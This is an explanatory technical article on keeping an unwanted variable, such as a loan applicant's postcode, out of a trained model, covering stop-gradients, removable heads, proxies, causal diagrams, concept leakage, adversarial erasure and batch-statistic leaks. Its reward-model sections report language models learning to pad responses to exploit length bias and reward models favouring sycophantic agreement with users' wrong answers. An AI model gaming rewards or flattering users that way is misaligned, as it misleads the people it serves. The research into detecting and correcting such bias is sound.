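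An excluded variable can also hurt performance when it is given to the model as a direct input. When the researchers gave a robot the correct contact maps as a third image, its average success rate fell from 94.0% to 88.3%, and its success rate on Long fell by 19 points. They suggest that the maps provided a shortcut that competed with the instruction.

The bank could not assume that a bridge would stay near zero. The robot's bridge did because the controller could already get the same information elsewhere. A postcode may help to predict default in ways that income and credit history don't, and if so, training on the main loss would tend to strengthen the connection from the first step.

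The bank should trace where the head's output goes, as well as where its gradient goes. If the branch forecast reaches only the staff who plan branches, the stop-gradient can work as intended. If the forecast also sets a weight, fills in a target, filters the data or feeds into the loan score, the postcode can shape the loan model even when no gradient from the head reaches it. The same applies if the output masks the main model's predictions during training, as in RUBi, a method for answering questions about images, or if it helps decide which finished model the bank keeps.

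## Can a removable head absorb a variable so the rest does not learn it?

A removable head can absorb much of a variable's effect, as long as the training data separate that effect from the ones the designers want to keep. The design is nearly the reverse of a detached head. Engineers feed the unwanted variable to a head and let that head contribute to the main prediction during training, so there is less training pressure on the rest of the model to learn the variable's effect. They remove the head after training.

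As an example, suppose four loan applicants each repay exactly x + 2v, where x is income and v is district, both in convenient units.

| Income (x) | District (v) | Amount repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

For these applicants, the best fit for a model given only income has a slope of 2, twice the true effect, because richer applicants tend to live in the district where people repay more. If the bank adds a district head and trains on the sum of the two outputs, the best fit has a slope of 1 for income and an effect of 2 for the district. The bank can then delete the district head and keep the slope of 1.

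It pays for this in accuracy, since the finished model underestimates every repayment in district 1 by 2.

### Answering questions without looking at the picture

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) used an absorbing head in models that answer questions about images. These models often ignore the image. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" whenever it is asked a banana's colour and usually be right. On VQA v2, a standard dataset, a model that saw only the questions still answered about 44% of them correctly.

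The main model has one encoder for the image and another for the question. Further layers combine their outputs and score every possible answer. RUBi adds a question-only branch, which takes the question encoder's output and produces a mask containing a number between 0 and 1 for each answer. During training, RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by this mask before computing the main loss.

When the question is about a banana's colour, the mask is high for yellow and lower for green and white. In Cadene and colleagues' example, if the banana is yellow, the mask raises the model's probability for the right answer from 0.8 to 0.94. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.3, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

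The mask also changes the gradients. The size of the gradient on the main model's score for the right answer is the mask value times the remaining error, so for the yellow banana it falls from 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.06, or about 0.05. Examples answerable from the question alone therefore have little effect on the main model, and the unusual bananas have relatively more.

The branch also has its own loss, which measures how well a small classifier at the end of the branch predicts the answer from the question. This loss trains the classifier and the branch's own layers. Cadene and colleagues blocked its gradient before the question encoder, which the main model shares, so that the encoder would not learn the question shortcuts directly.

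The isolation is only partial, because the main loss depends on the mask. The gradient of that loss flows back through the mask into the branch's layers and then into the question encoder, along a path that would not exist without the branch. A stop-gradient on the mask would block this path, and the mask would then act much like a detached weight.

The main test was VQA-CP v2, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, 80% of answers about banana colour are "yellow" in the training set, but most are "green" in the test set. RUBi raised accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%, averaged over five runs. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) later questioned how much scores on this test mean.

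Nearly all of RUBi's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65%, and questions with numerical answers, where it rose from 12.81% to 20.28%. On all other questions, including those about colours, accuracy stayed at 43.2%. On the ordinary VQA v2 dataset, where shortcuts learned in training also work in the test, RUBi lowered accuracy from 63.10% to 61.16%.

The effect of removing the branch's own loss depended on the main model. In the model above, accuracy fell by about one point. In UpDn, it fell from 44.23% to 39.47%, slightly below the 39.74% that UpDn reached without RUBi. A head can't reliably absorb a shortcut unless something trains it to predict from that shortcut.

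Engineers still use methods of this kind. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies one to deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models that see only the second sentence can use clues in its wording to guess the answer, and the method gives less weight to examples with many such clues.

### Splitting a reward into length and quality

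A reward model is the most literal case of a learned objective. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train a network to score the preferred response higher. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, so the language model is trained towards whatever the reward model has learned to favour.

People tend to prefer longer responses, so reward models learn to favour length, and language models trained on them learn to pad. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove this bias by putting two heads on the reward model's shared network. One outputs a quality reward and the other a length reward. For each pair, training uses the sum:

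ranking loss = −log σ(difference in quality reward + difference in length reward)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each difference is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's reward.

Suppose the quality head gives two responses the same score. Without a length head, the gradient raises the preferred response's quality score relative to the other's with a strength of 0.5. If the preferred response is longer and the length head adds 1 to its score, the strength falls to 0.27. If the preferred response is shorter and the length head subtracts 1, the strength rises to 0.73. The quality head therefore learns most from pairs in which people chose the shorter response, much as RUBi's main model learns most from the green bananas.

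The ranking loss can't decide which head learns what. Both heads are linear, so a single head could produce any sum that the two produce together. The quality head could keep the whole effect of length while the length head contributed nothing. Chen and colleagues added two terms to settle the split:

length loss = |correlation of quality reward with length| − correlation of length reward with length

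orthogonality loss = |dot product of the two heads' weights|

The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when length has no correlation with the quality reward and a perfect correlation with the length reward. The orthogonality loss is zero when the heads project the shared network's output onto perpendicular directions. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would help to minimise both terms, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. The ranking and length losses both change the shared network because there is no stop-gradient below the heads. The developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

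On pairs of responses from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human ratings, the correlation between reward and response length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

They also trained language models on each reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, the best models trained with ODIN beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward at every average length from 210 tokens up. This held even when the ordinary-reward models were trained with more compute and extra techniques, such as a length penalty. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred the ODIN models.

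However, a near-zero correlation does not show that the quality head ignores length. The accuracy figures change when the test pairs are split by which response people preferred.

| Preferred response | Ordinary reward model | ODIN quality head |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter one | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs, so a reward model that always agreed with them would score the longer response higher in 66% too. These figures imply that the quality head did so in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

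One likely reason is that the correlation pools responses to many different prompts, whereas each test pair compares two responses to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar gap with another method, which estimates the effect of length and subtracts it from the finished scores. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation in five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among responses to the same prompt it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The same-prompt correlation matters more because reinforcement learning acts on differences between responses to the same prompt.

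### When two explanations fit equally well

ODIN needed its extra terms to solve an identification problem, in which several splits between the heads fit the training data equally well. The bank has the same problem if its data contain only the first and last applicants in the table. An income slope of 2 with no district effect fits both applicants perfectly, as does a slope of 1 with a district effect of 2, or a slope of 0 with a district effect of 4. Training could end at any of these splits, and deleting the district head would leave a different loan model in each case. Adding an applicant with an income of 2 in district 0 and a repayment of 2 would rule out all but the second split, which is the correct one.

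Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out the conditions for search engines and recommendation systems. People click on the first result partly because it is first, so a model trained on clicks can mistake position for relevance. Many companies therefore train two networks, called towers, on the sum of their outputs:

probability of a click = σ(effect of position + relevance)

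They drop the position tower when they rank results for users. Hager and colleagues cite such models at Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube.

Suppose a result always appears first and 73% of people click on it. The effects of position and relevance must then add up to about 1 in log-odds, but the data can't show whether position contributes all of it, none or half. If the search engine sometimes puts the same result second, the change in clicks shows how much position matters. Hager and colleagues prove that not every result has to move, as long as swaps link all the positions in a chain, so that first place shares a result with second, second with third, and so on. Even without exact swaps, the two effects can be separated approximately if similar results appear in different positions and the relevance tower gives them similar scores.

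Even with good data, a relevance tower that is too simple to capture what makes a result relevant may make errors that correlate with position. The ranking system that collected the clicks can then make the bias worse. Hager and colleagues reduce this effect by weighting the training examples differently.

For the bank, the equivalent condition is that applicants with similar incomes and credit histories live in different districts. If one district has only rich applicants and another only poor ones, no training method can separate the effect of postcode from that of income using those records alone.

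Developers of reward models have an advantage because they can write the missing examples. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) describes training on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but similar lengths. These pairs serve the same purpose as the bank's extra applicant. The resulting reward models had less length bias, and the language models trained with them gave more concise responses.

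Such examples are harder to write for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from each model's internal numbers, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. An absorbing head would probably have the same problem, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer.

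### Length can be part of quality

A longer answer is sometimes better because it is fuller, so *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the length head but makes its weight depend on the prompt. According to Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 methods for correcting reward models, the resulting language model won 37% of comparisons with one trained on an ordinary reward and lost 28%. Its responses were also shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261.

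Bu and colleagues also built their own version of ODIN, which won 28% of its comparisons and lost 31%. On prompts where people favoured the longer response, separating out length in this way more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. The win-rate comparison does not clearly refute ODIN, because it used models at the same stage of training, when the ODIN model's responses averaged only 206 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues compared models at similar response lengths. Another team's version of ODIN did worse than the language model it started from, so that implementation may have failed.

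*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises ODIN for assuming a linear relation between length and reward, and fits a curve instead. The criticism has some merit, since ODIN's length loss measures only linear correlation. But in the original ODIN experiment, the correlation based on rankings rather than raw values also fell, from 0.338 to 0.006.

Correcting a bias more strongly can also reduce accuracy elsewhere. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the strongest correction gave the best overall score on a standard test but lowered accuracy on the test's easy pairs.

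Fein and colleagues found that some recent reward models overcorrect for length. They had a language model lengthen correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model became more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, became more likely to choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

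### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A length head absorbs length and any features correlated with it, but other unwanted features can stay in the quality reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

Lamparth and colleagues showed that correcting for length can make a different bias worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward from which they subtracted a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. The penalty did not change accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

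Their explanation is that phrases expressing doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound certain. Once length was penalised, dropping those phrases raised the reward in two ways. They ran each setting four times but used only one language model, one reward model and one training dataset. They also used a length penalty rather than a removable head. Still, discarding a length head would leave any preference for confident answers in the quality reward, so the same shift could happen.

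Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores computed on a fixed set of responses can be identical whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected for it. To tell these apart, developers have to train a language model on the corrected reward and measure several features of its output. None of the 30 methods in the survey, including ODIN, came with enough evidence of that kind.

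### Absorbing compared with detaching

An absorbing head has to help predict repayment during training, because otherwise the rest of the model would have to account for the postcode's effect by itself. So unlike the bank's branch head, it can't be completely detached while the model trains.

The bank might try to combine the two designs by training a district head on repayments alone, detaching its output and adding it to the loan model's prediction. With the four applicants in the table, the district head would learn the average repayment in each district, 0.5 and 3.5. The loan model would then fit what is left over, and its best slope for income would be 0.5, half the true effect, because income differs between the districts and the head would have absorbed part of its effect. Training the two parts together on a shared loss gives the correct slope of 1, because they can then exchange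 the information that a stop-gradient blocks.

Discarding a head does not erase the variable from the layers beneath it. ODIN's length head reads length from the shared network, so the length loss trains that network to make length easy to extract. The bank could avoid this pressure by feeding the postcode straight into the district head, as in the four-applicant example. But Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that the harder training pushed language models towards unbiased predictions, the more bias a probe could extract from their internal numbers. If the bank later fitted a new head to the same shared network, that head might be able to use the information the discarded one was meant to remove.

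## Will the shared network learn the variable from its main task anyway?

The shared network will learn the variable if it helps with the main task and can be inferred from the network's other inputs. A stop-gradient blocks the gradient from the prediction head, but the main loss can still train the shared network to represent the variable.

Saying that a network has learned postcodes can mean that a probe can recover the postcode from its activations, that changing that information would change the network's scores, or that gradients from the head's loss put the information there. Detaching the head rules out the third, but the first two may still be true.

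Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. No network had a head for the race of the tweet's author, and the researchers balanced the data so that race didn't help with either task. A new classifier could still predict race from the networks' internal numbers, with 64.5% accuracy after the sentiment task and 71.5% after the mention task, where guessing would give 50%. Tweets are an easy case because the race labels were based partly on the words people used.

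They then skewed the sentiment data so that one group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones, which made race useful for predicting sentiment. The network was still trained only on the main loss. Its accuracy at predicting sentiment rose from 67.4% to 79.5%, and the accuracy of recovering race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%.

### What a proxy is worth

Suppose repayment depends on v, a measure of the applicant's district, and the loan model isn't given v but is given x, whose correlation with v is 0.9. If x and v both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best linear estimate of v from x is 0.9x, which explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance in v.

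Learning that estimate lowers the main loss. In the simplest case the target is v itself and the model predicts wx, so the expected squared error is 1 − 1.8w + w². At w = 0 the slope is −1.8, so the first training step raises w. Training stops at w = 0.9, where the error has fallen from 1 to 0.19. This calculation doesn't involve a branch head, so detaching one wouldn't change the result.

Several weak proxies can together predict v well. An input whose correlation with v is 0.7 explains 49% of the variance in v. If their errors are independent, two such inputs together explain 66%, and ten explain 91%. A bank that deletes only its best proxy may therefore remove very little of the information about v.

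All this assumes that v improves the prediction of repayment. If the district adds nothing to that prediction once income is known, the main loss does not train the model to estimate the district, even if doing so would be easy.

### Reading the reward off a diagram

A causal influence diagram can show which of these situations a designer is in. Its points represent variables and its arrows represent causal effects, with special marks for the model's decision and the quantity that training optimises. For the bank, the decision is the loan score and the quantity is the main loss, which depends on the score and on actual repayment.

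Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a procedure for checking whether a model could gain from knowing a variable:

1. Mark the decision and every input the model sees, apart from the variable in question.
2. Start at the loss and move backwards along the arrows, without passing through a marked point.
3. At any unmarked point, it is also possible to turn round and move forwards.
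4. On reaching a marked point while moving forwards, turn round and move backwards again.

Encoding the variable may lower the model's loss if this walk can reach the variable, but otherwise an ideal model gains nothing from it.

Suppose district affects income, income affects repayment, and the model sees income. Tracing back from the loss, we reach repayment and then income, which is marked, so we stop there. The main loss therefore doesn't reward estimating the district. Now suppose district also affects repayment directly, perhaps because a large local employer is closing. We can then trace back from the loss to repayment and directly to district. The main loss now rewards estimating the district, and income becomes a proxy for it as well as a cause of repayment. This is why the best income slope for the four loan applicants was 2 when the true effect was 1.

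An attached branch head adds another loss that the shared network can reduce by encoding facts about districts. Detaching the head removes that loss from the shared network's diagram but leaves every arrow into repayment in place.

A model can also respond to a variable it has no reason to infer. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and gender affects neither. The best predictor ignores gender. It responds to race, because a change of race would change the school and so the prediction, but adding race to the inputs would not make it more accurate when the school is already there. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the response to race disappears. The bank's scores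 will likewise differ between districts wherever incomes do, even if the model never estimates a district.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the input is for. Everitt and Ortega's paper compares two universities that both consider which department an applicant chose. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women. Gender affects admission by the same path in both, but only the second university has a reason to infer an applicant's gender.

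Hiding a variable can make it useful for a model to infer. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts who will pass a music exam from the result of an earlier test. Men and women are equally able and pass the exam equally often, but the earlier test is biased because all the able men pass it and only 90% of the able women do. A path runs from the loss back to the exam result and then to musical ability, forwards to the earlier test, which is marked, and back to gender. Knowing gender would help the model interpret the biased test.

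Without gender as an input, the best predictor under squared error scores women 0.04 lower than men on average. Adding gender lets the predictor correct for the bias, which removes the gap. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, for squared error and similar losses, supplying the variable always removes the incentive to widen a gap in this way. Supplying the district would not help a bank that wants to keep districts out of its scores, because the model would still reproduce any real difference in repayment between districts.

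The diagrams can rule out a reward but can't confirm one. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models whose diagrams allowed predictions to widen a gap under a loss of this kind, and the gap widened by more than 0.01 in only 16% of them. The results also describe ideal predictors. If training stops short of the best solution, a real network may depend on a variable that the ideal one would not use.

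### Blocking gradients when the weights are shared

The blocked-gradient experiments by Wu and colleagues are the cleanest measurement I know of what real training does in this situation. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, and its computation at each position can use the hidden states (internal numbers) from earlier positions. Wu and colleagues detached those earlier hidden states, so an error at position 8 could no longer change the weights based on what they computed at position 5.

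Position 5 is like the bank's shared network, and position 8 is like its branch head. This case is harder than the bank's because the head and the network beneath it use the same weights.

Wu and colleagues call a model myopic if no position does anything for the sake of later ones. With shared weights, that takes some care to define. Let ℓᵢ be the loss at position i, which depends on the weights at every position up to i. Weights θ̃ are myopic if

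θ = θ̃ minimises the sum over i of ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

The last slot holds the weights used at position i, and the other slots hold the weights used at earlier positions. So if the earlier positions keep using θ̃, no other weights at the current position would give a lower total loss across all positions. Minimising ℓᵢ(θ, …, θ) instead would be a mistake, because changing θ would also change the computation at earlier positions, and training could again reduce the loss by making them prepare for later ones.

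They prove that training with blocked gradients reaches myopic weights if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, and depends more on what the weights do at the current position than on what they did at earlier ones. The loss of a real network is not bowl-shaped, so the theorem explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

In their artificial task, the model receives a random number x and a coin flip at each of 64 positions. The coin comes up heads with probability p. On tails the model has to return x, and on heads it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The model can do this efficiently by computing and storing each sine at its own position, so that later positions only have to add. But a position's own sine is never part of its answer, so only errors at later positions can train the model to compute it there.

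At p = 0.3, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0030 and the blocked model's was 1.03, not much better than always answering zero. Probes found each position's own sine in the first layer of the ordinary model. The ordinary model learned to store the sines even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of them are never needed.

Blocking mattered much less when Wu and colleagues used real text. They trained a model with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. They measured cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next word or word-part.

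| Training | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Gradients to earlier positions blocked | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

The blocked model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier positions. Wu and colleagues explain this with the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which is that the model produces features useful to later positions without any training signal from errors at those positions. The blocked model was slightly better than the unblocked model at the start of a passage, but fell behind as more text accumulated.

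They also tested whether the ordinary model gave up accuracy on the next word to prepare for later ones. They froze it and trained a new model solely to predict the next word, using the ordinary model's earlier hidden states. The new model reached 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy.

Wu and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, but the evidence for this growth is weaker. They started from models already trained with full gradients and continued training for 10 million short sequences. The blocked versions therefore inherited any features the models had already learned from errors on later tokens, so I would not use the size of the gap to predict what would happen in a large model trained from scratch.

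### What later work found

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces where individual features come from by splitting the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts. The direct part comes from that position's own prediction, and the pre-cached part comes from later positions that read the feature. The shared part comes through routes that bypass the feature, but it still changes the feature because every position uses the same weights. Wu and colleagues' method of blocking gradients removes only the pre-cached part.

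The researchers tested this on Othello, a board game where the position of the pieces determines the legal moves. They trained a model on lists of random moves, then used probes to recover the contents of each square. Some squares made no difference to the next legal move, so the model didn't need to represent them for its immediate prediction. It represented them anyway, though less well than the others. For these squares, the estimated direct influence was indistinguishable from zero. The pre-cached influence was positive, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 3.05, and the shared influence was larger, at 2.93 to 9.91. A stop-gradient between positions would not have removed the shared influence.

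A shared network can't learn a feature from its main task if that feature isn't useful for the prediction at any position, which is why sharing did not help the models with blocked gradients in the sine task.

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on simple children's stories. Cross-entropy was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with blocked gradients, a gap six times as large as the one in GPT-2. The two experiments differed in both their data and the placement of the stop-gradient. Wu and colleagues put it before the weights that convert a hidden state into the form later positions use, so those weights could still learn from errors at later positions. Rofin and colleagues put it after those weights, which prevents most of that learning. I suspect the placement accounts for a good part of the difference, though nobody has compared the two placements directly.

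Even with this stricter block, probes recovered parts of speech and other grammatical features about as well as after ordinary training. The network still learned grammar because the immediate prediction depends on it.

The same paper supports the breadcrumbs explanation in a larger model, Gemma 2, which has about 2 billion weights. Features that mainly served later positions contributed less to predicting upcoming words than features that served the current position. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that hidden states carried information mainly about the next few words in a grammar task, but about much more distant steps in a path-finding task.

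### Leaks from a stage that never saw the task

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the blocked positions still trained on a related task, but concept-bottleneck models show that a component can pass on information even when it trains on something irrelevant. These models first predict a few human-named concepts, such as "increased tremors", and then make the final prediction from those concepts alone. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), engineers can train the two stages together, independently, or in sequence, fitting the final stage to the outputs of the trained concept stage. Training in sequence affects the concept stage in the same way as a stop-gradient, because no error from the final task reaches it.

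*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used this arrangement to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data, so both true labels were "no" for every picture. A model that relied on those labels could only guess, but the final stage still got 69% of the pictures right.

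It could do so because the concept stage outputs probabilities. Of two pictures that are clearly not fours, one may still look slightly more like a four than the other. These small differences correlated with the main way in which the pictures varied (−0.72 for "four" and −0.67 for "five"). That pattern alone is enough to classify 86% of the digits correctly as odd or even. Randomly defined concepts leaked information in the same way.

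Training both stages together can make the leak almost total. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had outputs for only two. A network given the true labels for those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two outputs had learned to encode the missing concept too. A stop-gradient would remove the training pressure to do this, but some information would still leak without that pressure.

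One obvious remedy is to round each probability to yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that models which round their concepts, and learn them independently of the task, by definition can't leak. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts captured more about the data than one might expect. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term only when a learned concept carries more information about the answer than the true concept does, so a set of true yes/no labels can be informative without leaking. For the bank, the definition matters less than the information, because a list of true yes/no facts about an applicant could still identify a district.

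*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that rounding and fully independent training also reduce performance, because the two stages can't adapt to each other.

### Pushing the information out

Detaching a prediction head stops it from training the shared network either to represent a variable or to remove it, whereas adversarial removal trains the network to remove it. Engineers add a head, called the adversary, that is trained to predict the excluded variable from the shared network's output, and they train the shared network to make those predictions fail. The code differs mainly at the boundary between the head and the shared network, where a stop-gradient multiplies the head's gradient by 0 and adversarial removal multiplies it by −λ.

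Training the shared network against an adversary deliberately gives up the guarantee that the variable does not affect the network's updates. The adversary's errors depend on the variable, and those errors change the shared weights at every step.

Elazar and Goldberg tried adversarial training on their tweet models. The adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy after the sentiment task and 63.1% after the mention task. For the sentiment task, accuracy was 59.7% on tweets that hadn't been used in the adversarial training. The network had learned to defeat one particular adversary, which is easier than removing everything that any classifier could use to predict race.

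Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five at once brought the sentiment figure down to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train. Setting λ to 5 also reduced sentiment accuracy to chance. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers never to trust the adversary's own score, and to check with a separately trained classifier instead.

Concept erasure changes a network's internal numbers after training. The early methods find the directions in those numbers that correspond to a variable and remove them. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) explains that this protects only against linear probes. Suppose an internal number r is 0 for everyone in one district, while in another it is 1 for half the people and −1 for the other half. The average of r is 0 in both districts, so a linear method finds nothing to remove, but squaring r identifies the district perfectly.

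Nonlinear methods do better. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared several on the language model BERT, fine-tuned for each task. Nonlinear probes could still recover race or gender at 12 to 14 points above chance after the best of the earlier methods was applied. The paper's own method, Obliviator, brought the strongest probe tried down to about chance. It removes the dependence on race or gender a little at a time, checking for nonlinear patterns as it goes.

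The loss in accuracy on the main task varied. Obliviator removed race from the tweet data with little loss. Removing gender from short biographies made it noticeably harder to predict people's occupations with BERT, but only slightly harder with a newer model from DeepSeek, provided the method could see the occupation labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model mixes information about gender and occupation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that its method hid a variable better when it removed more dimensions from the model's internal representation, which also leaves less information for the main task.

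Some of the lost accuracy, however, comes from the data, and no model can avoid it. The four loan applicants had incomes of 0 and 1 in district 0, and 1 and 2 in district 1. To hide the district completely, a number computed from income alone must be the same for incomes 0 and 2, because otherwise it would reveal at least one applicant's district. The applicants with incomes of 0 and 2 repaid 0 and 4, and the two with an income of 1 repaid 1 and 3. Both pairs average 2, so the bank's best prediction from such a number is 2 for everybody, and income no longer helps it predict repayment.

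The bank could keep some of income's usefulness by giving the erasure method each applicant's district and having it subtract the average income there. The two applicants with an income of 1 would then have scores based on 0.5 and −0.5. Nobody could learn anything about district from these numbers, but people with the same income would get different scores because of where they live.

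## What leaks through weights, batch statistics and gradient clipping?

A detached head can still affect the shared network if the two share a cap on the size of each update, averages taken over a batch of applicants, or weights that another loss also trains. A few lines of code fix the shared cap, but shared weights may require a separate network.

### One cap for all the gradients

Gradient clipping stops an unusual batch from destabilising training. The software usually treats all the gradients as one vector and computes its length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the length exceeds a cap, the software shrinks every gradient by the same factor.

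In the three-weight example with the head detached, the gradient on the shared weight θ is −4 whatever the value of v. This is what happens to it when a cap of 1 covers all three weights:

| v | Gradient on θ | Gradients on φ and ψ | Length | Clipped gradient on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −8, −4 | 9.8 | −0.41 |
| 3 | −4 | 0, 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 10 | −4 | 28, 140 | 142.8 | −0.03 |

When v = 3, the head happens to predict its target exactly, so θ gets the full permitted update. When v = 10, the head's prediction is so far off that θ barely changes.

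Clipping never changes the sign of a gradient, so it can't turn a batch against the main loss, but it changes how much the batch counts, much as a detached weight would. Suppose a model consists of one constant, c, which starts at 5, and two batches have targets of 0 and 10. The main gradients are 10 and −10. Clipped on their own to a length of 1, they become 1 and −1, which cancel, so c stays at 5. Now suppose the head's gradient has a length of 15 on the first batch and 0 on the second. If the main and head gradients are clipped together, the first batch's main gradient shrinks to 0.55 while the second's is still −1, so c rises. If the head keeps making the same errors, c settles at about 9.6.

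A real head would improve with training, but districts with few applicants might stay hard to predict throughout, and their residents would then have less influence on the loan model.

The bank can prevent this by clipping the shared network and the head separately, which gives θ a gradient of −1 in every row of the table. Separate optimisers also work if each has its own cap. They don't help if the program clips all the gradients in one call before either optimiser runs. In that case, even two separate networks would leak.

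### Statistics from the rest of the batch

Batch normalisation is a common way to keep a network's internal numbers in a convenient range. It subtracts each number's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation over that batch, so the result for one applicant depends on who else is in the batch.

Suppose the bank normalises income this way and then fits a straight line to the repayments of its four applicants. If all four are in one batch, the best slope is 2, as before. If the bank instead makes one batch per district, the two incomes in each district (0 and 1 in district 0, 1 and 2 in district 1) become −1 and 1. The best slope, converted back to units of income, is then 1, which happens to be the true effect of income. The district has changed the loan model without being an input or contributing to any gradient.

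He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, found a leak of this kind around a branch that receives no gradient. Their main network is given one crop of a picture and is trained to pick out another crop of the same picture from thousands of candidates. The branch without gradients is a second network that processes the candidates. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the main network's.

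The software divided each batch of 256 pictures among eight processors and normalised each group separately. Both crops of a picture were in the same group, so the same statistics left traces in their internal numbers. The first network could find the right candidate by matching those traces, without learning much about what was in the picture. Its accuracy at matching crops quickly rose above 99.9%, but its accuracy at recognising objects soon fell.

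He and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the pictures among the processors before the second network processed them, and restoring the order afterwards. The two crops then had statistics from different groups of pictures. The same problem occurred in a version that trained both networks by gradients, so the stop-gradient made no difference to it. Having each network compute its own statistics wasn't enough to prevent it either, because both computed them from the same pictures.

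The effect on performance can be large. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) tested an object detector whose head classifies many regions of each picture. With one picture per processor, all the regions in a normalisation batch came from the same picture and carried information about one another. The detector scored 30.7 on a standard accuracy measure in this setup, 41.7 when the researchers shuffled regions among processors, and 41.1 without normalisation in the head.

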